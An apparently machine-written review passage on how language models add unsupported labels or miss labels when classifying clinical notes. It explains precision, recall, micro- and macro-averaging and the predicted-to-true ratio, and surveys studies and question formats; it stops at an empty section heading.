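# Unsupported and missed labels when language models classify clinical text

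## What counts as an unsupported label or an omission

Multi-label classification assigns each text zero or more labels from a list. Here the texts are clinical notes, the free-text records that doctors and nurses write about patients, and the labels are diagnoses, symptoms or risk factors. For a long time, people did this by hand or trained a separate program for each list. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can attempt it from written instructions alone.

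The labels are used in several kinds of work. Medical coders attach standard codes to a hospital stay, largely for billing. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) reports an average of roughly fifteen codes per discharge summary in MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records. Researchers selecting patients for a study (a cohort) need to know who has which condition. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models about 29 conditions in each of 380 notes. Cancer registries have to find the reportable tumours in pathology reports, and psychiatric services want to flag patients at risk of suicide. Labels are also used to sort incident reports. In *MADE*, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) built a test from reports of medical device problems, which have an average of almost nine labels each from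 a list of 1,154.

### One note, four labels

Take a short invented note:

> Man, 41. Has thought about ending his life most evenings for three weeks; no plan. Has never attempted suicide. Brother died by suicide in 2019. Scars on left forearm from a kitchen fire.

The list has four labels: suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life), suicide attempt, exposure to another person's suicide, and self-injury without suicidal intent. It comes from work on psychiatric records by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Label Classification with Generative AI Models in Healthcare*. The output can be a 1 or a 0 for each label, the format that Li (2025), in *Explainable Suicide Phenotyping from Initial Psychiatric Evaluation Notes*, uses. Four possible outputs for this note:

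| Output | Ideation | Attempt | Exposure | Self-injury | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| With an unsupported label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| With an omission | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| With an invented label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "bereavement" |

The self-injury label is unsupported because the scars came from a fire. Leaving out exposure is an omission because the brother's death is in the note. "Bereavement" may well be true of this man, but the list has no such label, and the database that receives the output has no place to put it. The same thing happened in *CARE* (2026), which describes a collection of recordings from people with various medical conditions. A model had to choose emotions from a fixed set, but it occasionally returned "anxiety", "frustration" or "shock", which were not in the set.

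A 0 means only that the note does not support the label; the patient may still have the symptom or history in question. *Exploratory Analysis of Nationwide Japanese Patient Safety Reports on Suicide* makes this explicit in its instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When asked whether an inpatient had shown depressive symptoms before a suicide or an attempt, the model was to answer "No" even if the report was unclear. If the man in the note had hidden an earlier attempt from his doctor, a 0 for attempt would still be the correct output.

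*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that many language-processing tasks assume a single label for each text. If only one label were allowed and the right one was ideation, a model that chose attempt would produce a false positive for attempt and a false negative for ideation. *NEAR* (2022), a paper on recognising clinical concepts in text, explains that every wrong choice in such a task adds one to both totals, so the totals are always equal. They can differ when the model may give any number of labels. In the table above, adding self-injury produces a false positive and no false negative, and dropping exposure does the reverse. A model can also make both errors in the same note. The answer "ideation, self-injury" would have the right number of labels, but it would wrongly include self-injury and omit exposure.

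Some scoring rules hide omissions even when patients have several conditions. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had models interview simulated patients with one to four conditions each. When models got credit for naming at least one true condition, they scored better as the number of conditions grew, but they almost never named all four conditions when a patient had four.

### The counts and the scores

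To score a system, people first label a set of notes themselves. Their labels are the reference standard. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues a medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident those from the other, both under a senior radiologist. Each pairing of a note with a label then falls into one of four boxes:

- true positive (TP): the model gave the label and the reference standard has it;
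- false positive (FP): the model gave it and the reference standard lacks it;
- false negative (FN): the model did not give it and the reference standard has it;
- true negative (TN): neither has it.

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, recall (or sensitivity) the share of the correct labels that the model found, and specificity the share of absent labels that it correctly left out:

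$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{recall}}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Specificity is the only one of these scores that uses true negatives, so it makes a system look better than it is when the list of labels is long. With Agarwal and colleagues' 1,154 labels, a system could attach twenty wrong labels to every report and still have a specificity above 98%.

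There are two ways to get one score for a whole list. The micro-average pools the counts of all labels and then applies the formula. The macro-average applies the formula to each label and takes the plain mean. For a list of $L$ labels, following the formulas in *How is a data-driven approach better than random choice* (2016):

$$\text{precision}_{\text{micro}} = \frac{\sum_j TP_j}{\sum_j (TP_j+FP_j)} \qquad \text{recall}_{\text{micro}} = \frac{\sum_j TP_j}{\sum_j (TP_j+FN_j)}$$

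$$\text{precision}_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j \text{precision}_j \qquad \text{recall}_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j \text{recall}_j \qquad F_{1,\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j F_{1,j}$$

Micro-averaged F1 is the ordinary F1 formula with pooled counts. An invented test on 100 notes shows how far the two averages can part:

| Label | In reference | Given | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
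|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 40 | 50 | 36 | 14 | 4 | 46 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attempt | 30 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exposure | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Self-injury | 20 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Pooled (micro) | 100 | 100 | 74 | 26 | 26 | 274 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean (macro) | | | | | | | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

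This system misses eight of the ten notes with exposure to suicide. These misses barely change the micro-average, because exposure is rare. In the macro-average, exposure counts as much as ideation, and F1 drops by ten points. The right average depends on whether the rare labels matter to the user. The choice does not always change which model scores higher. Mukherjee and colleagues ranked their 46 models by both averages and got nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97).

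Recall is undefined when a rare label never appears among the reference labels. None of the 180 notes from the first hospital in that study had psychosis as a reference label, so recall for psychosis there is zero divided by zero, and scoring it requires a convention. *Learning to Weight for Text Classification* (2019) sets F1 to 1 when a label has no true positives, false positives or false negatives, because the classifier correctly assigned it to no documents. Under this convention, a macro-average over a long list of labels can include many perfect scores for labels that never occurred.

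### The predicted-to-true ratio

Precision and recall together also reveal whether a system gives too many labels or too few. Divide the number of labels given by the number in the reference standard:

$$\text{predicted-to-true ratio} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN}$$

Anyone with a published precision and recall can work this out without the counts, since, as long as there is at least one true positive,

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \times \frac{TP+FP}{TP} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN}$$

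If recall divided by precision is above 1, the system over-predicts, meaning it gives more labels in total than the reference standard contains. If the ratio is below 1, the system under-predicts. This shortcut requires pooled counts, so it works only for a single label or for micro-averaged scores. In the invented test, the model gave exactly as many labels as the reference standard contains, yet macro-averaged recall divided by macro-averaged precision is just under 0.8.

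Weather forecasters have long used the same quantity under the name "frequency bias". *Forecast verification*, a reference page by meteorologists, illustrates it with a made-up year in which forecasters announced rain on 120 days and it rained on 105, a ratio of 1.14. The page also warns that the ratio measures only relative frequencies, and not how well the forecasts match what happened. Rearranging the formula shows why:

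$$FP - FN = (\text{ratio} - 1) \times (TP+FN)$$

The ratio reflects the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, but not their total. At a ratio of 1 the two numbers are equal, whether both are zero or in the hundreds. In the invented test, both are 26. The test's pooled ratio of 1 also hides opposite errors on individual labels, with ideation at 1.25 and exposure at 0.2.

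Real systems can also have a ratio near 1 while making many errors of both kinds. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, one of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, had a recall of 63.0% and a precision of 65.0%, so its ratio is 0.97. Given how often the 29 conditions occur in the reference standard, it must have added around 570 labels that the reference lacks and missed around 620 that the reference has. Kesmen and colleagues found the same pattern in individual patients. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 named exactly two diagnoses in 100 of its interviews with patients who had two, and both were right in 29. When given the whole record, which is closer to reading a note, it named two diagnoses for 87 such patients and got both right for 44.

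F1 has the opposite limitation, since it reflects the amount of error but not the direction. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, have nearly equal F1 scores of 70.3% and 71.2%, but their ratios are 0.73 and 1.21. A hospital that replaced GPT-4 with Llama would go from too few labels to too many, with almost no change in F1. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model, is an extreme case, with a recall of 100%, a precision of 15.1% and a ratio of 6.6. About 15% of all the note-and-condition pairs in the reference standard are positive, so this model labeled nearly every pair positive.

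### Which errors are hallucinations

So far, a false positive has meant any label that is not in the reference standard. Writers disagree about whether to call such a label a hallucination, and the numbers they report depend on which definition they use.

*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* defines hallucination broadly, as any extracted feature that matches nothing in the reference annotations. This definition is practical because a computer can count such errors without anyone rereading the notes, but annotators' mistakes then count as the model's errors. In one case, the model extracted "Denies dyspnea", which was in the text, but the annotators had marked only the equivalent phrase "negative shortness of breath".

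Other writers reserve "hallucination" for content with no basis in the text. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* reports a second review of 83 labels that GPT-5.2 assigned but the reference standard lacked. The reviewers found no clear hallucinations. They judged 45 of the 83 labels to be probably valid and attributed the rest to errors such as overlooking a negation, inferring a condition from a drug, or treating a past condition as current. The narrow definition has merit because misreading a sentence is a different fault from inventing content, and probably needs a different fix.

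The definition of hallucination can greatly change the measured rate. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) found a rate of 35.2% in model-written clinical notes when it counted reasonable inferences, such as a diagnosis of reflux disease drawn from heartburn and regurgitation, as hallucinations, and 9.1% when it did not. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) uses the term more broadly to include omissions, so its definition does not separate the two errors. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* treats them separately, defining hallucination as added clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails, and omission as missing important information.

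This report follows a usage close to that last one, with three terms for added labels. An *apparent false positive* is a label that the model gave but the reference standard lacks, and that no one has yet checked against the text. If a check shows that the text does not support the label, it is an *unsupported label*, or hallucinated label, whether the model misread something or made it up. The self-injury label in the invented note is unsupported even though the scars are real, because the patient's chart would contain the same false entry in either case. An *invented label* is an output that is not on the permitted list, such as "bereavement" above or a diagnosis code that does not exist. It has a separate name because software can catch it by comparing the output with the list, without anyone reading the note.

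By this definition, up to 38 of the 83 multiple-sclerosis labels were unsupported. The exact figure depends on what counts as support. For example, a note that lists insulin but never mentions diabetes may or may not support a diabetes label. Mukherjee and colleagues expected their models to infer some diagnoses from drugs and laboratory results, whereas a registry might accept only what the pathologist wrote. Either rule can work, as long as the annotators and the model get the same one before counting starts.

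An *omission* is a label that the text supports but the model did not give. The reference standard can be wrong about omissions too. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies reports of reportable cancers, and counted 478 false negatives and 25,448 false positives among 418,516 reports. When the researchers read a sample of each, many of the false negatives contained phrases such as "Negative for malignant cells", so the classifier had been right to exclude them. Nine of the 30 sampled false positives had clearly reportable findings.

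## How often language models add or miss labels in clinical text

In a study of 46 language models by Mukherjee and colleagues, 23 gave clinical notes more labels than the reference standard contains, and 23 gave fewer. Whether a model gave too many or too few was closely related to its maker, size and age. Other studies show that the same model can give too many labels on one task and too few on another.

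### Forty-six models, 29 yes/no questions

Of the 380 notes, 180 were admission notes from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland and 200 were discharge notes from a Boston hospital. The 29 conditions come from the Elixhauser index, a list researchers use to summarise a hospital patient's other illnesses. By the reference standard, their frequency ranged from 192 of the 380 patients for hypertension to nine for drug abuse.

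Mukherjee and colleagues asked about one condition in one note at a time, so each model received 11,020 questions. They instructed the models to end each answer with yes or no. Some models didn't comply, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to convert each answer to yes or no. They dropped the 4% of answers that were missing or unreadable. Four models were commercial, two from OpenAI's GPT series and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 42 were open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. Thirteen belong to Meta's Llama family and 29 to Alibaba's Qwen family.

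Six of the 46, from the highest ratio to the lowest (the figure before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it):

| Model | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Predicted-to-true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.0 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6 | 69.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 66.7 | 78.8 | 0.85 |
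| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 83.1 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 0.8 | 17.8 | 0.04 |

The precision of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which answered yes to nearly everything, is what any such model would get on this test. The reference standard has 1,666 positive pairs of note and condition. A model that always answers yes is right about all of those and wrong about the other 9,354:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{1666}{1666+9354} = 15.1\%$$

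This is the prevalence, the share of all pairs that are positive. The ratio is then one divided by the prevalence, or 6.6, the highest score any model can get here. A model that guessed at random would also have a precision of about 15%, however often it answered yes, because its positive answers would be a random sample of the pairs.

So Llama 2 7B, with a precision of 16.8%, did hardly better than guessing. It also failed to give a usable answer to 31% of the questions, and its row covers only the rest. Qwen 2 0.5B also did hardly better than guessing, but it almost always answered no. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the previous version at the same size, failed in the opposite direction.

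The more capable models have a weaker tendency to over- or under-predict, and its direction varies by developer. All four commercial models under-predicted. Of the 13 Llama models, all but Llama 3 70B over-predicted. Eight of the 12 Qwen models in versions 1 and 1.5 over-predicted, but only three of the 17 in versions 2 and 2.5 did. GPT-4 missed about 650 of the 1,666 reference labels and added about 200 that were not in the reference. Llama 3.3 70B missed about 400 and added about 550.

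Model size improved precision far more than recall. In Mukherjee and colleagues' regression on the open-weight models' answers, a model with ten times as many parameters had about 3.6 times the odds that a condition it reported was in the reference standard, but only 1.06 times the odds of finding a condition that was there. Newer open-weight models had higher precision and lower recall. Qwen 2 72B had a recall of 68.5% and a precision of 76.7%, while its successor of the same size, Qwen 2.5 72B, had 58.4% and 80.9%. The newer model therefore missed more diagnoses. Its ratio of recall to precision was 0.72, down from 0.89, and its F1 was also lower.

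These results need some discounting. The study came out in November 2026, but nearly all of its models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what a hospital would install now. The reference labels are also less reliable than the sample size suggests. The senior radiologist spot-checked the two annotators' work, but nobody labelled any of the notes a second time, so we don't know how often two readers would have disagreed. The prompt also did not specify whether to count illnesses from years ago. If a model leaves out old illnesses and a reader includes them, the model will have many recorded misses even if neither misread the notes.

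### Why scores per note can hide added labels

Llama 3.3 70B was close to balanced on the 29 conditions, but it over-predicted more clearly in Bai, Cui and Finkelstein's *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). They tested it and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B on 500 notes from a public collection of medical transcriptions. The models had to list the heart and lung symptoms and signs that each note explicitly mentions, such as cough or a heart murmur. A nurse and an informatician with coding experience had labelled the notes.

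With counts pooled over all notes, the scores were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Predicted-to-true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Only 69 of the 500 notes contained any such symptom, with about 92 symptoms in total. The scores imply that Llama added roughly 46 symptoms and gpt-oss about 10, while the two models missed nearly the same number (13 and 12).

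Bai and colleagues first scored the same outputs by calculating precision and recall for each note and averaging over the notes. This gave Llama a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.97, compared with pooled scores of 0.63 and 0.86. The averages were higher because 431 notes had no heart or lung symptoms, and each of these counted as a perfect match if the model returned nothing for it. A program that returned an empty list for every note would have had an average recall of 0.86. Bai and colleagues added the pooled scores because of this problem.

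Llama had an average precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.83 on the 69 notes that contain symptoms. These averages make it look slightly more prone to missing symptoms than to adding them, but they exclude the notes without symptoms, where every error is a false positive. Excluding those notes removes most of the opportunities for false positives, and probably most of Llama's actual ones. Testing a system only on patients known to have a condition will underestimate over-prediction in the same way.

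The pooled ratio also hides differences between labels. For abnormal heartbeat, Llama had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.42, so it gave the label about twice as often as the annotators did. For abnormal blood pressure readings, it had a recall of 0.29 and a precision of 0.40, so it gave the label less often than the annotators did, and most of the labels it gave were wrong.

Bai and colleagues obtained all of these scores with a procedure that split the work into an extraction step and a coding step, then deleted any entry that contained a word such as "possible" or "implied". On the 93 notes they used to develop the method, Llama had an average precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.92 with bare instructions, compared with 0.86 and 0.94 with the full procedure. Much of the over-prediction therefore came from the set-up rather than the model.

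### Newer models and longer lists

Models released since then differ in whether they more often add or miss labels. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* reports 83 apparent false positives and 22 misses for GPT-5.2 on neurology notes. In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 missed labels more often than it added them on free-text entries from a German stroke registry, with a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 83.3% with their first prompt.

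Hospital diagnosis coding shows both tendencies in the same model. The American code list has over 70,000 entries, so the model has to come up with candidates itself and cannot answer a question about each. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, gave six models 150 discharge summaries and a set of tools for searching the official code books. The software rejected any code that the model had not first found with a tool, which ruled out invented codes. For three of the models they also ran a version without tools, in which the model had to code from memory. They scored rare, uncommon and common codes separately, going by how often each code appears in the hospital's past records. Dividing recall by precision gives these ratios:

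| Model | Tools | Rare codes | Uncommon | Common | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | yes | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | no | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | yes | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | no | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

All three models gave too many rare codes and too few common ones, with or without tools. One possible explanation is that the models sometimes picked an unusual, very specific code where the hospital's coder chose an ordinary one, which adds a false positive among the rare codes and a miss among the common ones. The published scores fit that explanation but cannot confirm it. The figures in the column for all codes also depend on the mix of notes, since Yock and colleagues chose a higher share of notes with rare codes than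 a hospital would normally see.

Despite a ratio near 1, Opus 4.6 with tools found fewer than half of the reference codes, and a little over half of the codes it gave were right. The worst omissions concerned injuries. American coding rules require extra codes for how and where an injury happened, but notes often contain no cue that these codes are needed. Working from memory, the three models found only 2% to 3% of the common codes of this kind.

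Some of these errors are disputable because the reference is the set of codes the hospital's coders entered. In one case, Opus 4.6 correctly coded a patient's colitis and appendicitis but also coded sleep apnoea, which the note lists under past medical history. The coders had left it out, so it counted as a false positive, though Yock and colleagues consider the model's choice defensible. The hospital's codes also include conditions that the note never mentions, so no one could identify them from the note alone.

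Small models that have to write out codes rarely predict too many. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, asked two small Qwen models for all the codes that apply to a discharge summary, and scored them on the 50 most frequent codes. Without examples or further training, Qwen3-4B had a precision of 52.7% and a recall of 5.5%, a recall-to-precision ratio of 0.10. Recall was low partly because the models often wrote codes in the wrong place or in a form that the scoring program could not read, so it discarded them. Those codes would not reach a hospital's database either. After training on labelled summaries, the same model had a precision of 70.1% and a recall of 75.2%.

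In *Clinical Term Extraction using Open-Source Small Language Models* (2026), two other small open models, each with seven billion parameters, also gave few false positives and missed more labels. The heavy over-labelling in that comparison came from an older kind of program that scores how similar the words of a text are to the words of a label. Its recall was 84.3% and its precision 23.0%, a recall-to-precision ratio of 3.7, so over-prediction is not limited to language models.

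Two further results suggest that the kind of label matters. *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (2026) covers social problems that affect health. Precision exceeded recall for six of its eight labels, meaning that those labels were missed more often than they were wrongly added. Recall was 94.8% for homelessness, which notes tend to state in standard words, but 25% for a history of emotional abuse, which clinicians describe in many different ways, though that figure rests on only four cases. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model instead added labels when deciding whether machine-written notes contained certain sensitive diagnoses. A human annotator checked 300 of its decisions and found that 19 of its 51 positives were wrong and that it had missed none. The model therefore reported about 1.6 times as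 many positives as there were. In 15 of the 19 errors, its only evidence was symptoms.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) gives precision and recall for still newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on questions about health records. Each case has one correct class, so a model that over-uses one class must under-use another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used one of the two "indeterminate" classes about 1.4 times as often as it should have and the other about 0.6 times as often. These ratios do not show whether Gemini would put too many labels on a note.

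### Two cases outside medicine

Whether a model adds or misses labels can depend on what its instructions tell it to do when it is unsure. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments by topic and sentiment, and decide whether each comment was hateful and whether it was sarcastic. Each of the four questions has exactly one answer, so this is not multi-label classification in the strict sense, but the questions about hate and sarcasm are yes/no questions, like those about the 29 conditions. The guidelines said to answer "No" in unclear cases, and the prompt added a preference for neutral labels.

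Human annotators went through 500 of the comments and found 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic ones. The models' totals for the same comments were:

| | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

On average the models flagged 14 comments as hateful, so they must have missed at least 32 of the 46, or 70%. Unlike the other three, Claude labelled almost as many comments sarcastic as people did, but not necessarily the same ones. On a larger set that all four models labelled, their agreement about sarcasm was no better than chance. Under-prediction did not extend to every label, since Claude labelled 231 comments negative and people labelled 90 negative.

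Pramanik and colleagues attribute the missing labels to the fallback instruction. That is plausible, but they did not run the same models without the instruction, and Claude received it too. Hate and sarcasm in informal Bengali may also be hard to recognise.

In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), models looking for money laundering made the opposite error, flagging 1.7 to 3.0 times as many transactions as were actually illicit in one dataset and 2.1 to 3.0 times as many in another. These models included gpt-oss-120B, which added and missed labels almost equally often on heart and lung symptoms.

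### Comparing ratios across tasks

Some tendencies hold within individual studies. When asked a yes/no question about each condition, small or early open-weight models mostly over-predict, though a few reject nearly every condition. The commercial models of 2023 and 2024 and the later Qwen models mostly under-predict on the same questions. Small models that write out codes without being trained to do so under-predict severely. Larger models doing the same give too few common codes and too many rare ones.

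It would be a mistake to merge these results into one league table of models. Several models appear in two tests, and their ratios move a long way between them:

| Model | Task | Predicted-to-true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes/no questions on 29 conditions | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Listing heart and lung symptoms | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Yes/no questions on 29 conditions | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Writing out codes, 50 most frequent | 0.03 |
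| Claude Opus 4.6 | Diagnosis codes, from memory | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Diagnosis codes, with search tools | 0.8 |

The ratio varies partly because of the form of the question and partly because of arithmetic. A model that labels everything has a ratio of one divided by the prevalence, so the maximum differs widely between tasks. It is 6.6 for the 29 conditions combined, 2.0 for hypertension, which half of the patients had, and 42 for drug abuse. A ratio of 2 for hypertension would therefore mean that the model had labelled practically every patient, 188 of them wrongly, while the same ratio for drug abuse would mean that it had assigned 18 labels when nine patients had the condition.

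The reference standards differ as well. Mukherjee and colleagues had people read the notes to identify the conditions, whereas Yock and colleagues used codes that a hospital had assigned for its own purposes. Even a careful reference can be less accurate than the model. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled 24,434 chest scan reports for 18 findings and agreed with the existing labels 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements. Of the 97 in which they judged only one label correct, that label was GPT-5.4's in 72.

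## Why models add labels, and how the form of the question matters

The form of the question has the strongest experimental support of the suggested causes of unsupported labels, because researchers can change it while keeping the model and the texts the same. The number of labels on the list that the text doesn't support also matters, because each one is another chance for the model to add a label wrongly. The evidence is less direct for three other explanations: that models write labels in sequence, that they rely on what is typical of patients instead of what is written in the note, and that their training rewards giving an answer over "not stated".

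### Writing labels one after another

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a raw score for every possible next token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the raw score of label $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. In the note about the man with suicidal thoughts whose brother died by suicide, ideation and exposure are both correct. If their raw scores are 6 and 2 and all other scores are negligible, ideation gets a probability of 98% and exposure gets 2%. Scores of −2 and −6 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. The 2% therefore measures how likely exposure is as the next word compared with ideation, not whether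 the note supports exposure.

Ma and colleagues traced this competition in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models ten worked examples, had them list all the labels that applied to a new text, and recorded the probability of every label at each step. None of the texts were clinical, and most came from social media, with emotions or moral values as labels.

At each step, the larger models and those with extra training put nearly all the probability on one label, often one whose probability was close to zero a step earlier. A model that ranked the labels by how well they fit the text would instead write the second most likely label next. On SemEval, a set of tweets with 11 emotions as labels, the second most likely label at the first step did not come next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, it usually never appeared.

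The probabilities also looked much the same whether a model was about to write another label or had just reached its last. The choice of worked examples did affect the number of labels. As Ma and colleagues raised the share of examples with several labels, the share of outputs with several labels rose roughly in step.

This suggests one way a prompt can cause over-prediction. People who write prompts may pick examples with many labels to show the full format, and the model may then give several labels to notes that support only one. By the same mechanism, examples with few labels can cause the model to omit labels that a note supports.

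Ma and colleagues did not count false labels, so the link between writing labels in sequence and adding unsupported ones is an inference. Their closest evidence is that the second label in each output was correct less often than the first, but that could mean only that the models write their most likely label first. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. In the 8-billion-parameter models, a token in a label already written got at least eight times the average weight of a token in the prompt. An early false label could therefore make related ones more likely, such as "attempt" after "self-injury", but they did not test for this.

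They tested only Llama models and caution that other families may behave differently. *Koa-decision* (2026) nevertheless treats the finding as general and describes a method that reads the probabilities of all labels in a single step.

Writing from left to right cannot be the only reason that lists go wrong. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in without having to go from left to right. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), one such model scored far worse when it filled in a whole list of labels at once than when it judged each label separately. Its lists contained repeated labels ("amusement, amusement, amusement") and fragments such as "a insult". The paper attributes this to the model's training, which included too few long, structured lists.

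### Four ways to ask for the labels

There are four common ways to ask a model for labels:

- With a free list, the model names whatever conditions it finds.
- With a closed list, it picks from labels in the prompt.
- With separate yes/no questions, it judges one label at a time and does not see its other answers.
- With a forced pass, it writes a single answer that contains "true" or "false" for every label.

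Asking about each label in a separate question prevents the model from inventing labels, since the question supplies the label. Requiring the model to answer for every label in a single pass keeps it from skipping any, but its later answers can still depend on its earlier ones.

An early comparison covers the first three. Hassan, Hanafy and Fouda (2024), in *Automated Multi-Label Annotation for Mental Health Illnesses Using Large Language Models*, had five models look for depression and stress in Reddit posts. Their pooled scores give these predicted-to-true ratios:

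| Model | Separate yes/no questions | Closed list | Free list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.39 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.68 | 1.14 | 1.44 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.05 |

Every model over-predicted in every format. Separate yes/no questions gave the highest recall for all five models, but also the highest ratio for three. GPT-4o mini found 94% of the reference labels with yes/no questions and 72% with the closed list. Its precision was 56% with the questions and 63% with the list. Phi's ratio hardly changed between formats. Mistral NeMo answered yes so often that it correctly rejected stress in only about 4% of the posts without it.

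The wording within a format could matter just as much. Hassan and colleagues also tried a closed list with four fixed answers: depressed, stressed, both or normal. Mistral's recall for depression was 34% with this version and 86% when it could write any combination of the two labels. The yes/no and closed-list prompts included an instruction to choose the most probable label if a post was unclear, which may have encouraged extra labels. The free-list prompt did not, so the columns differ in more than format.

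Hassan and colleagues then compared the formats on six disorders, and separate yes/no questions scored much higher. But most of the reference labels in that test came from the models' own answers to those questions. Llama 3 70B reached an F1 of 0.99 with the yes/no questions largely because its answers were scored against labels taken from those same answers.

Other comparisons don't show a clear advantage for separate questions either. Ma and colleagues showed the models one label at a time and asked whether it was "reasonable". They avoided "yes" and "no" because the models sometimes rejected a correct label when another fitted better. Compared with having the model list its labels, asking about each one separately raised the 70-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.39 to 0.43 on one set of emotions but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral values.

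The 8-billion-parameter model did worse with separate questions on both datasets. Ma and colleagues compared its probability for each label with the share of human annotators who chose that label, and found an average gap of about 0.5. Because most labels do not apply to most texts, gaps that large must come mainly from probabilities that were too high. This fits the results on the 29 conditions, where several small models answered yes to nearly every question.

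*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz et al., 2025) compared separate questions with a forced pass through 24 labels for the emotional effect and tone of Polish texts. After training on the task, a one-billion-parameter model had a higher F1 with separate questions on 21 of the 24 labels, though often by only a few points. An eight-billion-parameter model did better with separate questions on 14. Separate questions had a clearer advantage when the smaller model faced a label without any training on the task. The paper does not report precision and recall, so it is unknown whether the errors were mainly unsupported labels or missed ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the reference labels in a forced pass.

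Asking about each label separately means 24 questions for 24 labels. Langner and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by putting the label at the end of the prompt. The instructions and the text before it are then identical for every question, so the computer can process them once and reuse the result.

### Listing first and choosing afterwards

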